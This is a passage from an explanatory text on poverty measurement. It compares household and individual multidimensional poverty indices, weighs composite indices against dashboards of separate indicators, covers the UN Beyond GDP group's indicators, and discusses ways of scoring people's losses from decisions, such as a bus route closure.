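| Women's poverty rate minus men's | 2 points | 14 points |
| Rate for people aged 50 and over minus rate for those aged 7 to 18 | 2 points | 46 points |
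| Dimension that contributes most to poverty | Health | Education |

The two rules explain the last row. The restrictive rule raised the share of people counted as deprived in nutrition by 25 percentage points, while the expansive rule missed much of the deprivation in schooling. More people were poor by their own scores than by their household's, because many households where most adults had little education included one young person with at least five years of schooling.

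The household index misclassified 22% of men and 27% of women. It counted poor men as non-poor as often as it counted non-poor men as poor, but it counted poor women as non-poor more often than the reverse. Klasen and Lahoti found no gap in schooling between boys and girls aged 7 to 18, so much of the gender gap among adults dates from a time when far fewer girls went to school, and educating girls today will not remove it for their mothers.

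To find out how much inequality lies within households, Klasen and Lahoti used a multiple of the variance:

*V* = (4/*n*) × the sum of (*c*ᵢ − *c̄*)²

Here *c*ᵢ is a person's deprivation score, *c̄* is the average score and *n* is the number of people. Total inequality is the sum of inequality within households and inequality between household averages. In the example family, *V* is 0.076 when calculated from the members' own scores and 0 when calculated from the household score. In India, inequality within households made up 30% of total inequality in individual scores. Lawrence Haddad and Ravi Kanbur had found a similar share in 1990 with calorie data from the Philippines, where 30% to 40% of inequality was within households.

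Measuring deprivation by household or by individual hardly affected the ranking of Indian states, and the correlation between the two indices across states was above 0.97. Household scores are therefore good enough for identifying the poorest states, but not the poor people within them.

### Undernourished people outside poor households

A household's wealth is an unreliable guide to its members' nutrition. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2019) found that roughly three quarters of undernourished women and children in sub-Saharan Africa lived outside the poorest 20% of households, and around half lived outside the poorest 40%.

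If undernourishment were unrelated to wealth, about 80% of undernourished people would live outside the poorest fifth of households and 60% outside the poorest two fifths. The actual figures are not far below these, so choosing households by wealth reaches undernourished people only slightly better than choosing households at random.

Unfair sharing of food within families is only one possible explanation for this finding. A child can also lose weight because of diarrhoea or a parasite, and richer households in a village may drink the same dirty water as poorer ones. The global MPI includes nutrition as an indicator, so the finding is not a direct criticism of it. But one undernourished child adds only 1/6 to the household's score, so if the household has no other deprivations, no one in it counts as poor, including the child.

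### When men and women look almost equal

Individual measures do not always show a large gender gap. In *Gender and Multidimensional Poverty in Nicaragua*, Espinoza-Delgado and Klasen (2018) applied an individual measure to 29,381 people of all ages from a 2014 survey. With equal weights on education, health and living standards, women were about 4% less likely to be poor than men. Women had slightly more schooling, while men reported fewer illnesses.

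Part of this similarity comes from the measure itself. Eight of its ten indicators describe the home, such as its floor, its water supply and how many people share a bedroom. A husband and wife have the same results on all eight, so they can differ only in schooling and health.

Espinoza-Delgado and Klasen then added a fourth dimension for adults. They counted people aged 18 to 59 as deprived in this dimension if they were unemployed, worked without pay, or stayed out of paid work to look after relatives or do housework. They counted people aged 60 and over as deprived if they had no income of their own. With this dimension included, Nicaraguan women were clearly more likely to be poor than men, so whether women are found to be poorer depends on whether unpaid work counts as a deprivation.

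Using individual scores also affects the overall poverty rate differently across countries. The rate was higher with individual scores in India, but Espinoza-Delgado and Klasen report that Franco found it was lower in Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. Such differences would be expected if the balance between restrictive and expansive rules differs between indices and the amount of inequality within homes also varies.

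### Schooling inside the households of the global index

The surveys used for the global MPI record each household member's schooling, although the index does not use it person by person. *Two-thirds of the world’s poor have no educated females at home* (2021), from OPHI, one of the index's publishers, also uses these records to look inside households. It reports that 836 million poor people lived in households where no woman or girl had completed six years of schooling. This figure includes the men and boys in those households.

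MPPN reports that 622 million of these people lived in households where nobody had completed six years of schooling, so the index correctly counted those households as deprived in years of schooling. The index did not count the other 215 million as deprived in schooling because they lived with at least one man or boy who had completed six years, although no woman or girl in their households had. These 215 million were poor because of other deprivations. The figures exclude women in the same position whose households were not poor.

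The education of a single child can have the same effect. In South Asia, 37.5 million children, or one in eight, are "pioneer children", the first in their household to complete six years of schooling. When a twelve-year-old girl completes her sixth year, her parents and grandparents no longer count as deprived in years of schooling, though their own education has not changed. MPPN adds that a third of pioneer children live with another child aged 10 to 17 who has not completed six years and does not attend school.

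Alkire and Ul Haq (2025), in *Analyzing Individual Disadvantages alongside Household Poverty to Illuminate Gendered and Intrahousehold Disparities*, recommend keeping the household measure and analysing the individual data beside it. For children who are out of school, for example, an analyst would ask:

1. How many live in poor households?
2. How many are girls?
3. How many live with another child of school age who does attend?
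4. What other deprivations do their households have?

If most out-of-school girls live in poor households where no child attends, the obstacle may be cost or the lack of a school. If many have brothers who attend, a new school will not be enough. Alkire and Ul Haq applied this method to seven South Asian countries and found significant differences in school attendance between boys and girls. They also used it with a monetary poverty line in Pakistan, so it does not depend on the MPI. The method uses existing surveys, so it can examine only the deprivations they record for individuals.

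### Measures that start from individuals

Other researchers have designed surveys to measure individual deprivation. The Individual Deprivation Measure had its first trial in the Philippines in 2013, where Sharon Bessell found rather little gender inequality. The International Women's Development Agency (IWDA), an Australian organisation, has developed it into a programme called Equality Insights. IWDA says the surveys cover 15 areas of life as well as assets, and that researchers have used them in seven countries in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. Participatory research with more than 3,000 people in six countries informed the choice of topics.

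IWDA's *What is multidimensional poverty?* explains that interviewers speak to every adult in a household and record each one's age, sex and disability. They can therefore compare a husband with his wife, or a disabled woman with her sister-in-law. UTS-ISF and IWDA (2025) describe a comprehensive in-person version of the survey and a shorter telephone version, which is quicker and can be used where interviewers can't visit.

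UNICEF's Multiple Overlapping Deprivation Analysis (MODA) uses the child as its unit of analysis. Analysts choose different indicators for younger and older children, since a baby needs vaccinations and a ten-year-old needs schooling. They then count the areas of life in which each child is deprived and look at which deprivations occur together.

UNDP counts children as poor if they live in poor households, whatever their own condition. A government that wants to know how children are faring needs indicators that describe children, not just their households. In Tonga, a government report produced with UNICEF put the share of children in multidimensional poverty at 25.3%, according to UNICEF's *Fast Facts* (2026).

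National statistics can combine individual and household measures. Mexico's official measure assesses schooling, health care and social security for each person, and housing and basic services for the household. Lenders are also becoming more interested in individual measures. The Asian Development Bank examined deprivation person by person in its main statistical report for 2026, according to ADB's *Measuring Individual-Level Multidimensional Deprivation* (2026).

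### The case for households

Household measures have lasted for good reasons. Members of a household share many things. A tap in the yard, for example, gives all of them access to clean water. They can also benefit from each other's abilities. In 1998 the economists Kaushik Basu and James Foster argued that one literate person helps everyone at home, for example by reading the instructions on a medicine bottle. On this view, UNDP's rule for schooling is a rough way to record a real benefit.

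Vijaya and colleagues answer that people may not have equal access to the household's literate member. They add that a difference in education can itself create a disadvantage. A woman who cannot read may have less say in family decisions if her husband can read than if neither of them can. His literacy could therefore harm her as well as help her. Even if it helps more than it harms, it does not give her what her own education would, such as a chance at jobs that require one.

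Household scores have a clearer advantage in cost and coverage. UNDP needs the same indicators for over a hundred countries, and most of the detailed individual surveys have been small and specially designed. This advantage matters less for nutrition and schooling than for safety or control over money. Standard surveys already record individuals' height and weight and each person's years of schooling, so analysts can score people separately on these without extra interviews.

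For most purposes, it makes sense to score people individually where the data allow and to use household data for goods that household members share, though some difficult choices remain.

### Comparing people of different ages

Tests of schooling have to vary with age. In India, Klasen and Lahoti expected everyone over 12 to have completed five years of schooling, and checked whether children from 7 to 12 were on track to do so. They had no information on the schooling of younger children, so they counted them as deprived if at least half of the household's older members were. A five-year-old's schooling score therefore described her relatives, although the index was meant to measure each person's own deprivation.

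Espinoza-Delgado and Klasen used separate indicators for four age groups. A child under six was deprived in education if she did not attend preschool or school and the head of her household had less than nine years of schooling. An adult was deprived if he had less than nine years of schooling. Both deprivations had a weight of 1/3, which implies that they are equally bad. This is the indexing problem again, except that different functionings apply to the child and the adult, and neither can judge from experience how the other's deprivation compares with their own.

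Requiring the same amount of schooling for adults of every age also causes problems. Much of the 46-point difference between old and young Indians reflects how few schools there were sixty years ago. The deprivation is real, but current school policy won't reduce it. Mexico's measure sets a lower schooling requirement for older generations. This makes the figures more useful for judging current policy, but it also counts some people with very little education as not deprived.

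### Answers on behalf of others

Individual scores can miss differences within a household if the data were not collected from each person. In Karnataka, interviewers asked one woman in each household whether she could travel alone, and Vijaya and colleagues assigned her answers to every other woman there. If the interviewed woman was a mother-in-law who could travel freely, a young bride confined to the home would be recorded as free to travel too. The measure was supposed to reveal this sort of difference.

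Klasen and Lahoti had a similar problem with nutrition, because interviewers had weighed and measured only 60% of adults. They gave an unmeasured man the nutritional status of the other men in his household, or of the women if no men had been measured. The undernourishment rate stayed at 22% for both men and women after these substitutions. That is reassuring about the national rate, but it is little evidence that they correctly identified who was undernourished.

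Interviewing every adult, as Equality Insights does, avoids most of this. But infants and some people with severe disabilities cannot answer questions, so for them an observer has to rely on physical measurements or on relatives, who may be the cause of the deprivation.

### Shared goods that people use unequally

Treating a good as shared means assuming that everyone benefits from it equally. A family may own a motorbike that only the father rides. If the stove burns wood, the person who cooks breathes most of the smoke. Klasen and Lahoti calculated that 39% of Indian women under 50, and no men of that age, were directly exposed to cooking smoke. Lack of a toilet probably also affects women more than men.

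Both studies of India and the one of Nicaragua nevertheless give all members of a household the same result for most such goods, because surveys rarely record which members use them. All three studies acknowledge that this probably understates women's poverty.

Data on how people spend their time can help show differences in deprivation within a household. Klasen and Lahoti split the 1/18 weight for drinking water equally between the household's source of water and the time people spend collecting it. If the women of a household together spend more than an hour a day collecting water, each of them counts as deprived in the second half and the men do not. This adds 1/36, or less than 0.03, to each woman's score. An hour a day is about fifteen full days a year, and for a girl it may determine whether she finishes her homework or leaves school. A larger weight might be justified, but setting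 it would require knowing what she could otherwise have done with the time.

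## One index or a set of separate indicators

A *composite index* combines several indicators into one number, while a *dashboard* reports them side by side. An analyst using an index must give a weight to, say, the hours a girl spends fetching water. With a dashboard, the analyst can report those hours separately and let readers judge how much they matter. Economists have long disagreed about which is better, and the launch of the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) in 2010 intensified the dispute.

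### Ravallion's case for separate indicators

Martin Ravallion, who then directed the World Bank's development research group, became the best-known critic of composites. In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011), he accepts that adding up different things can make sense. GDP combines millions of goods and services, but statisticians weight them by market prices, and economists have a theory of what those prices mean and when they mislead. He calls a composite a "mashup index" when its producer has no such guidance and can choose almost any components and weights that the available data allow. The HDI and the global MPI are both mashups in this sense.

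*Newsweek* published an extreme example in 2010, a ranking of the "World's Best Countries" that put Finland first. Ravallion could not tell what "best" meant. When he put all the weight on health, Finland fell to 17th, and when he put it all on economic dynamism, China rose from 66th to 13th.

Ravallion also objects that composite indices contain trade-offs few readers would accept if they noticed them. In the global MPI, the death of a child adds as much to a household's score as a dirt floor, a wood stove and a lack of basic possessions combined. A defender could answer that the indicator is only a sign of poor health conditions in the home, not a valuation of the child's life. But then it is unclear what the weight of 1/6 measures. He adds that the right weights must differ between people, since access to a school matters more to a household with children.

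Changing an index's weights can greatly alter the decisions based on it even when the results are highly correlated, as defenders of composites often say they are. Ravallion examined a World Bank index of countries' policies and institutions, which the Bank uses to divide its cheap loans among poor countries. The version used for loans gives extra weight to governance, and its correlation with an equally weighted version was 0.96. The extra weight still changed the allocations of 31 of the 77 countries by at least a fifth, raising 16 and cutting 15. Small differences in score matter this much because a country's allocation per person rises with roughly the fifth power of its score, so a score 4% higher brings about 22% more money.

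His most practical argument is that each policy needs its own indicator. Suppose two districts of equal size have these deprivation rates:

| District | Low income | Poor services | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| South | 20% | 60% | 40% |

Each district can have either cash transfers or better services, and either programme ends half of the deprivations it addresses. Sending transfers to North and services to South ends deprivations equal to 30% of each district's population, while the reverse ends deprivations equal to only 10%. An official who saw only the averages could not tell which option was better.

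Supporters of the MPI answer that officials can break it down by indicator, as Alkire and Selden did for two districts of Lesotho. A lecture published by UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, describes the index as both a "headline and information platform". Ravallion agrees that the breakdown is useful, but he sees little reason to combine the indicators if officials have to separate them again before they can act.

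Governments can also improve a ranking without improving anything else. A cabinet minister told Ravallion that his president had ordered him to improve the country's low ranking in the World Bank's Doing Business index. The minister did so with a few simple legal changes, and readily admitted that they were unlikely to do much for development. A set of separate indicators only partly prevents this, because a government can also target a single indicator that is easy to change.

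Ravallion (2011) accepts some aggregation. In *On multidimensional indices of poverty*, he recommends a set of credible indices covering the dimensions of poverty that matter most in a particular place. Where analysts need weights, he thinks these should match, as far as possible, the choices that well-informed poor people would make.

### Two groups with the same dashboard

The main reply is that a dashboard leaves out the *joint distribution*, the pattern of which deprivations fall on the same people. Alkire, Foster and colleagues (2015), whose co-authors include the economist Maria Emma Santos, make this point in a survey of measurement methods. Consider two groups of four people and four indicators:

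| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First person lacks | Health, schooling, clean water, housing | Health |
| Second person lacks | Nothing | Schooling |
| Third person lacks | Nothing | Clean water |
| Fourth person lacks | Nothing | Housing |
| Dashboard | 25% deprived in each indicator | 25% deprived in each indicator |
| *M*₀ | 0.25 | 0 |

The last row uses equal weights and a poverty cutoff of 1/2. In group A, one person has a score of 1 and the others have 0, so *M*₀ is 1/4. In group B, everyone has a score of 1/4, which is below the cutoff, so nobody counts as poor. The two groups have identical dashboards, although most people would think it important that one person in group A lacks everything.

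Only a composite index that scores each person or household before adding up the population can reflect whether the same people have several disadvantages. The Human Development Index (HDI) instead combines national averages for health, education and income, so it would be the same whether one group of people had all the disadvantages or different groups had one each.

The example also depends on the cutoff. Under the union rule, everyone with a deprivation counts as poor and *M*₀ is 0.25 in both groups. With a cutoff of 1/2, *M*₀ differs between the groups only because it leaves out all four deprivations in group B, including one person's lack of clean water. Under the union rule, the squared count leaves no one out and still differs, at 0.25 in group A and 0.0625 in group B. But squaring the scores is a choice, as is setting a cutoff.

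How much the overlap matters depends on what a government can do about it. If four separate agencies could each fix one deprivation at the same cost for anyone who had it, both groups would need the same budget. But if deprivations make each other harder to escape, as Datt argues, the person in group A may need help with several at once.

### When the data come from different surveys

Analysts can observe overlapping deprivations only if one survey covers all of them for the same people. Many countries measure income in one survey and health in another, so analysts who want to observe the overlap have to leave something out. This helps explain why the global MPI has no income indicator.

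Decerf, Ferrando and Menyhert (2026), in *Multidimensional Poverty*, measured the cost of leaving something out. They used data from Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador, Ethiopia, Ghana and Uganda, where the same households had reported both their money and their other deprivations. They counted people as poor if they were poor in money, in other ways or in both. If *a* and *b* are the two poverty rates and *o* is the share of people who are poor in both ways, the total is

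*a* + *b* − *o*

If 30% of people are poor in one way and 40% in another, the share who are poor in at least one way could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many are poor in both. If the two kinds of poverty are statistically independent, 12% of people are poor in both ways and 58% in at least one.

Decerf and colleagues then compared populations as if they did not know how much the two kinds of poverty overlapped. Whatever fixed degree of overlap they assumed, their comparisons were closer to the true ones than comparisons using either poverty rate alone. Assuming that the two kinds of poverty were unrelated worked almost as well as the best possible assumption. Even a weighted sum of the two rates, which is a mashup index in Ravallion's sense, did better than either rate alone.

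Leaving out a dimension caused more error than guessing how deprivations overlap. This weakens the argument from the joint distribution for comparisons between regions or countries, but not for comparisons between people. Decerf and colleagues do not necessarily recommend their method for comparing people, because a government that gives a benefit to one household and not another should be able to justify this without relying on data about a third household.

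### Reporting overlaps without a weighted total

If one side objects to weights and the other wants to show overlapping deprivations, analysts could try to report the overlaps without weights. Several methods do this, and each works well on a small scale.

The simplest way to show how deprivations are spread across people is to publish how many people have none, one, two and so on. If 75% of people in group A have none and 25% have four, while everyone in group B has one, these counts show the difference even though both groups average one deprivation per person. The counts require no poverty cutoff, but they weight every deprivation equally. With the ten indicators of the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), a plain count would give living standards 60% of the weight, because six of the ten belong to that dimension.

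A Venn diagram avoids even this by showing every combination of deprivations separately. It is easy to read with three indicators, which produce eight combinations, but not with ten, which produce 1,024.

A measure of dependence summarises how strongly two deprivations go together. One option is to divide the share of people who have both by the smaller of the two deprivation rates. The result is 1 for every pair of indicators in group A and 0 for every pair in group B. Ten indicators have only 45 pairs, but figures for pairs can miss larger overlaps, as two other groups of four people show:

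| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| First person lacks | Health, schooling | Health, schooling, clean water |
| Second person lacks | Health, clean water | Health |
| Third person lacks | Schooling, clean water | Schooling |
| Fourth person lacks | Nothing | Clean water |

In both groups, half of the people have each deprivation and a quarter have each pair. But only group D has someone with all three, and only group C has someone with none.

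These methods largely satisfy both sides, because they keep the indicators separate, as Ravallion's followers want, and show which deprivations fall on the same people, as Alkire's followers want. Even a small table can be informative. Mexico's official figures, for example, sort people by whether they have only a low income, only a social deprivation, both or neither.

The methods still do not determine whether group C or group D is worse off. Someone who cares most about the worst-off person will say group D, where one person lacks all three things, but someone who counts people as poor if they lack at least two will say group C, which has three such people to group D's one. A government that must put one group first in effect needs a rule for combining deprivations.

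### The Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report of 2009

Governments have the same problem when they judge the progress of whole countries. In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, set up a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to study how to measure economic performance and social progress. The commission argued in its 2009 report that official statistics should put less emphasis on production and more on people's wellbeing. It also recommended that surveys cover several areas of life for each person, which would show whether the same people are deprived in more than one.

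The commission was wary of both a single index and a large set of indicators. Ravallion quotes its phrase "large and eclectic dashboard" for what results when indicators multiply. He also notes that the commission approved of the openly stated weights in composite indices but thought the value judgements behind them were often unclear.

The commission was firmest about keeping present wellbeing separate from sustainability. Social Watch's *Towards a 2030 Agenda Dashboard* quotes its comparison with a driver, who needs to know both her speed and how much petrol is left. A meter that added the two together would be useless. Similarly, a country might be living well by using up its forests and soil, and a single total could stay high until they were nearly gone.

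### The 31 indicators of *Counting What Counts*

In the Pact for the Future, a 2024 agreement, UN member states asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP in May 2025 to recommend them. Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, both economists, chaired the group, and Stiglitz was a member. It published *Counting What Counts* in May 2026, with 31 indicators in four parts:

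| Part | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Foundational principles (5) | Conflict deaths; discrimination and harassment; violence against women by partners; greenhouse gas emissions; biodiversity |
| Current wellbeing (14) | Household income; underused labour; time spent on unpaid care and housework; healthy life expectancy; low birthweight; reading and mathematics; computer skills; homicides; feeling safe after dark; life satisfaction; loneliness; satisfaction with public services; air pollution; safe drinking water |
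| Equity and inclusion (6) | Wealth of the richest 1%; income inequality; income poverty; women's pay relative to men's; rural people's access to roads; multidimensional poverty |
| Sustainability and resilience (6) | Produced capital; young people outside work, education and training; years of life lost to early death; trust in other people; confidence in the civil service; environmental assets |

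The group kept the list of indicators short so that governments would use it, and took nearly half of them from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which countries already monitor. It classed 11 of the 31 as indicators that countries do not yet produce regularly. Only 18% of countries have data on satisfaction with public services, and the biodiversity figures stop in 2014.

One of the 31, the multidimensional poverty index (MPI), is a composite. The group included it to record overlapping deprivations, which the other indicators can't do. An earlier proposal for monitoring the SDGs, *Indicator 3. Multidimensional Poverty Index*, had made the same exception, advising against composite indices in general but recommending the MPI as the only comprehensive measure of poverty beyond income.

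This is a sensible compromise, but it covers only the deprivations inside the MPI. The dashboard would not show whether the people who feel lonely also feel unsafe at night, or whether those with the lowest incomes breathe the dirtiest air.

### Why the group wanted a headline number

The group thought its dashboard would not be enough. When one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard doesn't show whether a country is better off overall, or how much progress it has made. GDP covers far less, but it gives journalists and politicians one figure that they can compare across countries and years. Participants in the group's consultations warned that if the alternative were too complicated, governments would keep using GDP by default.

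The group therefore recommended developing a small number of headline indicators to publish alongside GDP. But its members could not agree on any, "despite extensive deliberations". They noted that no way of combining dimensions is universally accepted, and that different assumptions can produce very different results. They described two possibilities instead.

The first is household income per person, adjusted for inequality. Countries more equal than a fixed reference level would have their figure raised, and less equal ones would have it lowered. The group left the formula open. One version uses the Gini coefficient *G*, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all:

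adjusted income = income × (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G*₀)

where *G*₀ is the reference level. If *G*₀ is 0.36, a country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini coefficient of 0.28 scores $22,500. A country with the same income and a coefficient of 0.52 scores $15,000. Most countries could calculate this now, but it includes nothing except income.

The second option starts from the adjusted income and reduces it again wherever a country falls short of a benchmark in health, environmental quality or another dimension. If the first country's life expectancy were low enough for a 10% reduction, its score would fall from $22,500 to $20,250. The size of each reduction should reflect how much people care about that dimension. Researchers have estimated this for life expectancy, but not yet for some other dimensions.

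For the second option, the group refers to *Beyond GDP: a synthetic index to measure multidimensional progress*, an unpublished 2026 paper by Benoît Decerf, Marc Fleurbaey, Carol Graham and Nora Lustig. The approach resembles the equivalent income that Fleurbaey favours for comparing people, because both express poor health and other disadvantages as a loss of income. Lustig co-chaired the group and Graham was chief editor of its report, but the members did not agree to adopt such an index.

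As the group describes them, both options start from figures for a whole country, so neither would show whether the people with low incomes are also the ones who die young. Alkire and her colleagues find the same weakness in dashboards. Both options also use weights, which Ravallion distrusts in composites.

The wish for a headline number is also the main departure from the 2009 report. The dashboard in *Counting What Counts* keeps current wellbeing and sustainability separate, as the earlier commission advised. But the group would ideally have its headline indicators reflect the whole framework as closely as possible, and an index that did so would combine current wellbeing and sustainability in one number. The two options avoid this by leaving out most of the sustainability indicators.

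### Reactions since May 2026

Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed 13 publications that responded to the report, mostly by researchers, journalists and international organisations. Nearly all welcomed the dashboard. Some argued that only a single headline index could compete with GDP, while others argued that it would defeat the purpose of replacing a single figure. The most common recommendation was to develop one or more headline indicators, often through an expert body. The group had suggested a scientific committee under the UN.

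Governments have begun formal negotiations, with Spain and Guyana as co-facilitators. Reviewers expect the negotiations to take years. Bizikova and Adhikari point out that a dashboard exposes persistent inequality and weak governance, and that some governments may prefer the measures they already use. Poorer countries and small island states often lack the statistical capacity to produce so many indicators. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, support the framework, but as former leaders of Iceland and Scotland they cannot commit those governments to it.

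The European debate shows why people like a headline number. Between 2010 and 2023, GDP per person grew by 25% in the United States and 17% in the European Union. In *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe*, Brosio and Giovannini (2026) reply that a European Commission index of wellbeing rose by 9.5 points in the EU in the same period and by only 1.2 in the United States. They also report that by 2022 the EU had overtaken the United States on income adjusted for life expectancy and inequality, a measure much like the UN group's second option.

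Giovannini was a member of the UN group, and one of the two writers worked on the wellbeing index. With the index, they could respond to the GDP figures more briefly than with a list of 31 indicators. But a reader who doubts their conclusion has to look at the components and weights, which the headline figure does not show.

### Diagnosis, communication and allocation

Both sides of the dispute accept that the right measure depends on its purpose. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design*, a chapter on designing poverty measures, quotes Ravallion in support.

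Separate indicators are best for diagnosis. A health ministry needs to know where people are undernourished, and a total that also counts roofing and schooling doesn't show this. When one survey covers several deprivations, analysts should also publish how often they occur together, because this shows whether separate programmes would keep reaching the same families.

A single number has advantages for public communication, provided that its publishers state how much a gain in one dimension counts relative to a gain in another. They can also let readers try other weights, as the OECD does on its Better Life Index website. Broad groups of countries usually reflect uncertainty better than exact ranks. Georgia came 18th in one edition of the Doing Business index, but the economists Høyland, Moene and Willumsen allowed for uncertainty and found that its true rank could have been anywhere from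 11th to 59th.

When allocating help between people, the right format depends on what is being allocated. As in the case of Asha and Ben, a council offering home care or places in a reading class needs only the indicator that matches what it offers. But if it has one grant that people could spend on anything, it has to compare someone who cannot read with someone who cannot leave the house. It then needs a score for each person, calculated from that person's own circumstances, which no number of national averages can provide. The score also needs weights that the council is prepared to defend to anyone it refuses.

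## From a level of deprivation to the size of a loss

A council with one grant to give needs to know who is worst off. If it is deciding whether to close a clinic, it also needs to know who would lose most. That may be somebody else, since the poorest person in the district may never use the clinic. *Affectedness* is how much a decision or outcome changes a particular person's situation. Poverty measures record levels of deprivation, so they don't show affectedness directly.

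Sen's 1979 lecture is mostly about equality, which compares people's totals. At the end, however, he remarked that we could also use an index of basic capabilities to measure changes, much as utilitarians use utility, and judge the strength of a claim by how much meeting it would raise the index. We can likewise judge the size of a loss by how much it lowers the index.

Sen also noted that marginal quantities are counterfactual. To find out what an extra unit of income does for someone, we have to compare what we observe with what would have happened without it. Losses are counterfactual too, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead. If health in a region is improving when its clinic closes, residents may be healthier a year later and still be worse off than if the clinic had stayed open.

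### Three ways to score a loss

Let *v* be a person's position on an index of capabilities that runs from 0 to 1. Let *v*₀ be her position without the decision and *v*₁ her position with it. We could score her loss, *L*, by any of three rules:

- **Size:** *L* = *v*₀ − *v*₁
- **Size with extra weight for the worse off:** *L* = *g*(*v*₀) − *g*(*v*₁), where *g* rises more steeply at low levels, as √*v* does
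- **Crossing a threshold *z*:** *L* = 1 if *v*₀ ≥ *z* and *v*₁ < *z*, and 0 otherwise

The rules can give completely different answers about who loses most. The table uses √*v* for the second rule and a threshold of 0.5 for the third.

| Person | Change | Size | With extra weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0.95 to 0.75 | **0.20** | 0.11 | 0 |
| Kofi | 0.25 to 0.10 | 0.15 | **0.18** | 0 |
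| Tom | 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.07 | **1** |

The size rule fits the meaning of affectedness best. The second rule also includes the fairness judgement that a given loss matters more if it falls on someone who already has little. This is reasonable, but anyone who scores losses this way and then gives the poorest people priority for compensation has counted their poverty twice. The threshold rule suits an entitlement like Nussbaum's, where we want to know whether a decision has pushed anyone below the minimum. But it treats Tom's slip from 0.55 to 0.45 the same as a fall from 1 to 0.

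### The jump at the poverty cutoff

Measuring a loss or gain by the change it makes to an existing poverty index doesn't work, as the four people in the counting example show. Neither Omar nor Lena has clean water, but Omar is much worse off, with a deprivation score of 2/3 to Lena's 1/3.

Giving Lena clean water would lower *M*₀ by 0.083, because she would no longer count as poor. Giving it to Omar would lower *M*₀ by only (1/18)/4 = 0.014, a sixth as much, because he would still count as poor. The water might help him just as much, but an official who had one tap to install and a target for reducing *M*₀ would install it for Lena.

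A loss can also leave *M*₀ unchanged. Hana has no deprivations. If a flood took away her clean stove, toilet, water supply, electricity and sound housing, her score would rise from 0 to 5/18, but *M*₀ would not change because her score would still be below the poverty cutoff.

Squaring the scores does not solve the problem, because the squared count falls more if Lena gets the water (0.028) than if Omar does (0.018). Without a poverty cutoff, the falls would be 0.008 for Lena and 0.018 for Omar. Omar's gain would then count about twice as much as Lena's, as we would expect from a rule that gives extra weight to the worse off.

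Using each person's own uncensored score also removes the jump, since Lena's and Omar's scores both fall by 1/18. But these scores still don't change when an existing deprivation gets worse. To measure a loss, we also need to know how far a person has moved within each dimension.

### Closing a bus route

Suppose a council closes a bus route. Ruth uses a wheelchair, and this was the only bus with a ramp that went to her workplace and her clinic. She has to give up her job and miss her appointments. She is naturally cheerful and has long been used to managing with little, so she reports being almost as satisfied with her life as before. Karl, who took the same bus to his office, is furious. He now drives there in his own car and pays for parking.

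| Out of 10 | Ruth before | Ruth after | Karl before | Karl after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported satisfaction | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Getting about | 6 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Holding a job | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Getting medical care | 8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the three capabilities | 7 | 2 | 9 | 8.7 |

Karl loses three times as much satisfaction as Ruth, but she loses 15 times as much capability as he does (five points versus a third of a point). The equal weights in the last row don't affect who loses more capability, because Ruth loses more in all three capabilities. We only have to assume that a point is worth about the same at different levels of the scale. With a threshold of 5 for each capability, Ruth falls below the threshold in all three and Karl in none.

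A welfarist could reply that reported satisfaction is a poor measure of utility, and that we should ask how strongly each of them would prefer to keep the bus. Ruth might well have the stronger preference. This is a good reply if she still wants what she has lost, but it fails if she has learned not to want it.

Cost-benefit analysts often measure preferences by what people would pay. In *The Acceptability and the Tolerability of Societal Risks*, Murphy and Gardoni (2007) object that people may not know enough about the risks they are pricing, and that the method does not require anyone to consider whether the costs are shared fairly. Karl could also probably pay more than Ruth, especially now that she has no wages.

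Some losses would not appear in a survey of what people do. In *Assessing capability instead of achieved functionings in risk analysis*, Murphy and Gardoni (2010) imagine a traveller who can get to work by three routes and always takes route A. A disaster closes route C. The traveller still takes route A, so her achieved functionings seem unchanged, but she has fewer options. Route A may also become slower as other people switch to it. If the authorities open a new route during the recovery, that gain will not appear in the survey either.

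Someone who cycles past Ruth's bus stop every day could lose an option in the same way. The cyclist loses almost nothing if the bus duplicated another route, but she loses a form of insurance if it was her only way to get to work with a broken leg.

Looking at capabilities also helps to find a remedy. In Berges's *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (2006), the philosopher describes a problem of "mismatch", where cash compensation does not fix what is wrong. If no taxi in the town can carry a wheelchair, a cheque won't get Ruth to her clinic, though it would pay Karl's parking bill.

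### Losses that cause further losses

Ruth may lose more than her job and her appointments. In their 2007 book *Disadvantage*, Wolff and the political scientist Avner de-Shalit call a disadvantage *corrosive* if it leads to others, and a functioning *fertile* if it helps a person to secure others. *On Fertile Functionings* (de-Shalit and Wolff 2013) gives drug addiction, homelessness and possibly uncontrollable debt as examples of corrosive disadvantages. Wolff described a typical chain to Politika: an addict may lose his home, he then struggles to get a job because he is homeless, and without a job he has little income and finds it hard to keep up relationships.

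We can add such effects to the score as expected losses:

total loss = direct loss + Δ*p*₁*L*₁ + Δ*p*₂*L*₂ + …

Here Δ*p* is the amount by which the decision raises the chance of a further loss, and *L* is the size of that loss. Suppose Ruth's chance of eviction rises from 2% to 12% if she loses her job, and eviction would be a further loss of 1.5 points. This adds 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 to her five points. We have to count each loss only once. Her lost job already has its own row in the table, so we should not also include it in the value of getting about.

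Knock-on effects can make the same immediate loss much worse for one person than for another. A £200 fine is a nuisance to someone with savings, but may cause someone already behind with the rent to lose her home.

Policies that help people in one way can harm them in another. Wolff's example is British slum clearance in the 1960s and 1970s. Councils moved people from very poor housing into tower blocks with better heating, sanitation and kitchens. The move also separated them from their communities, and the isolation led to loneliness, ill health, and dependence on alcohol and drugs. A council that measured only housing would have recorded a gain. Wolff thinks it may be impossible to say whether such policies leave people better or worse off overall.

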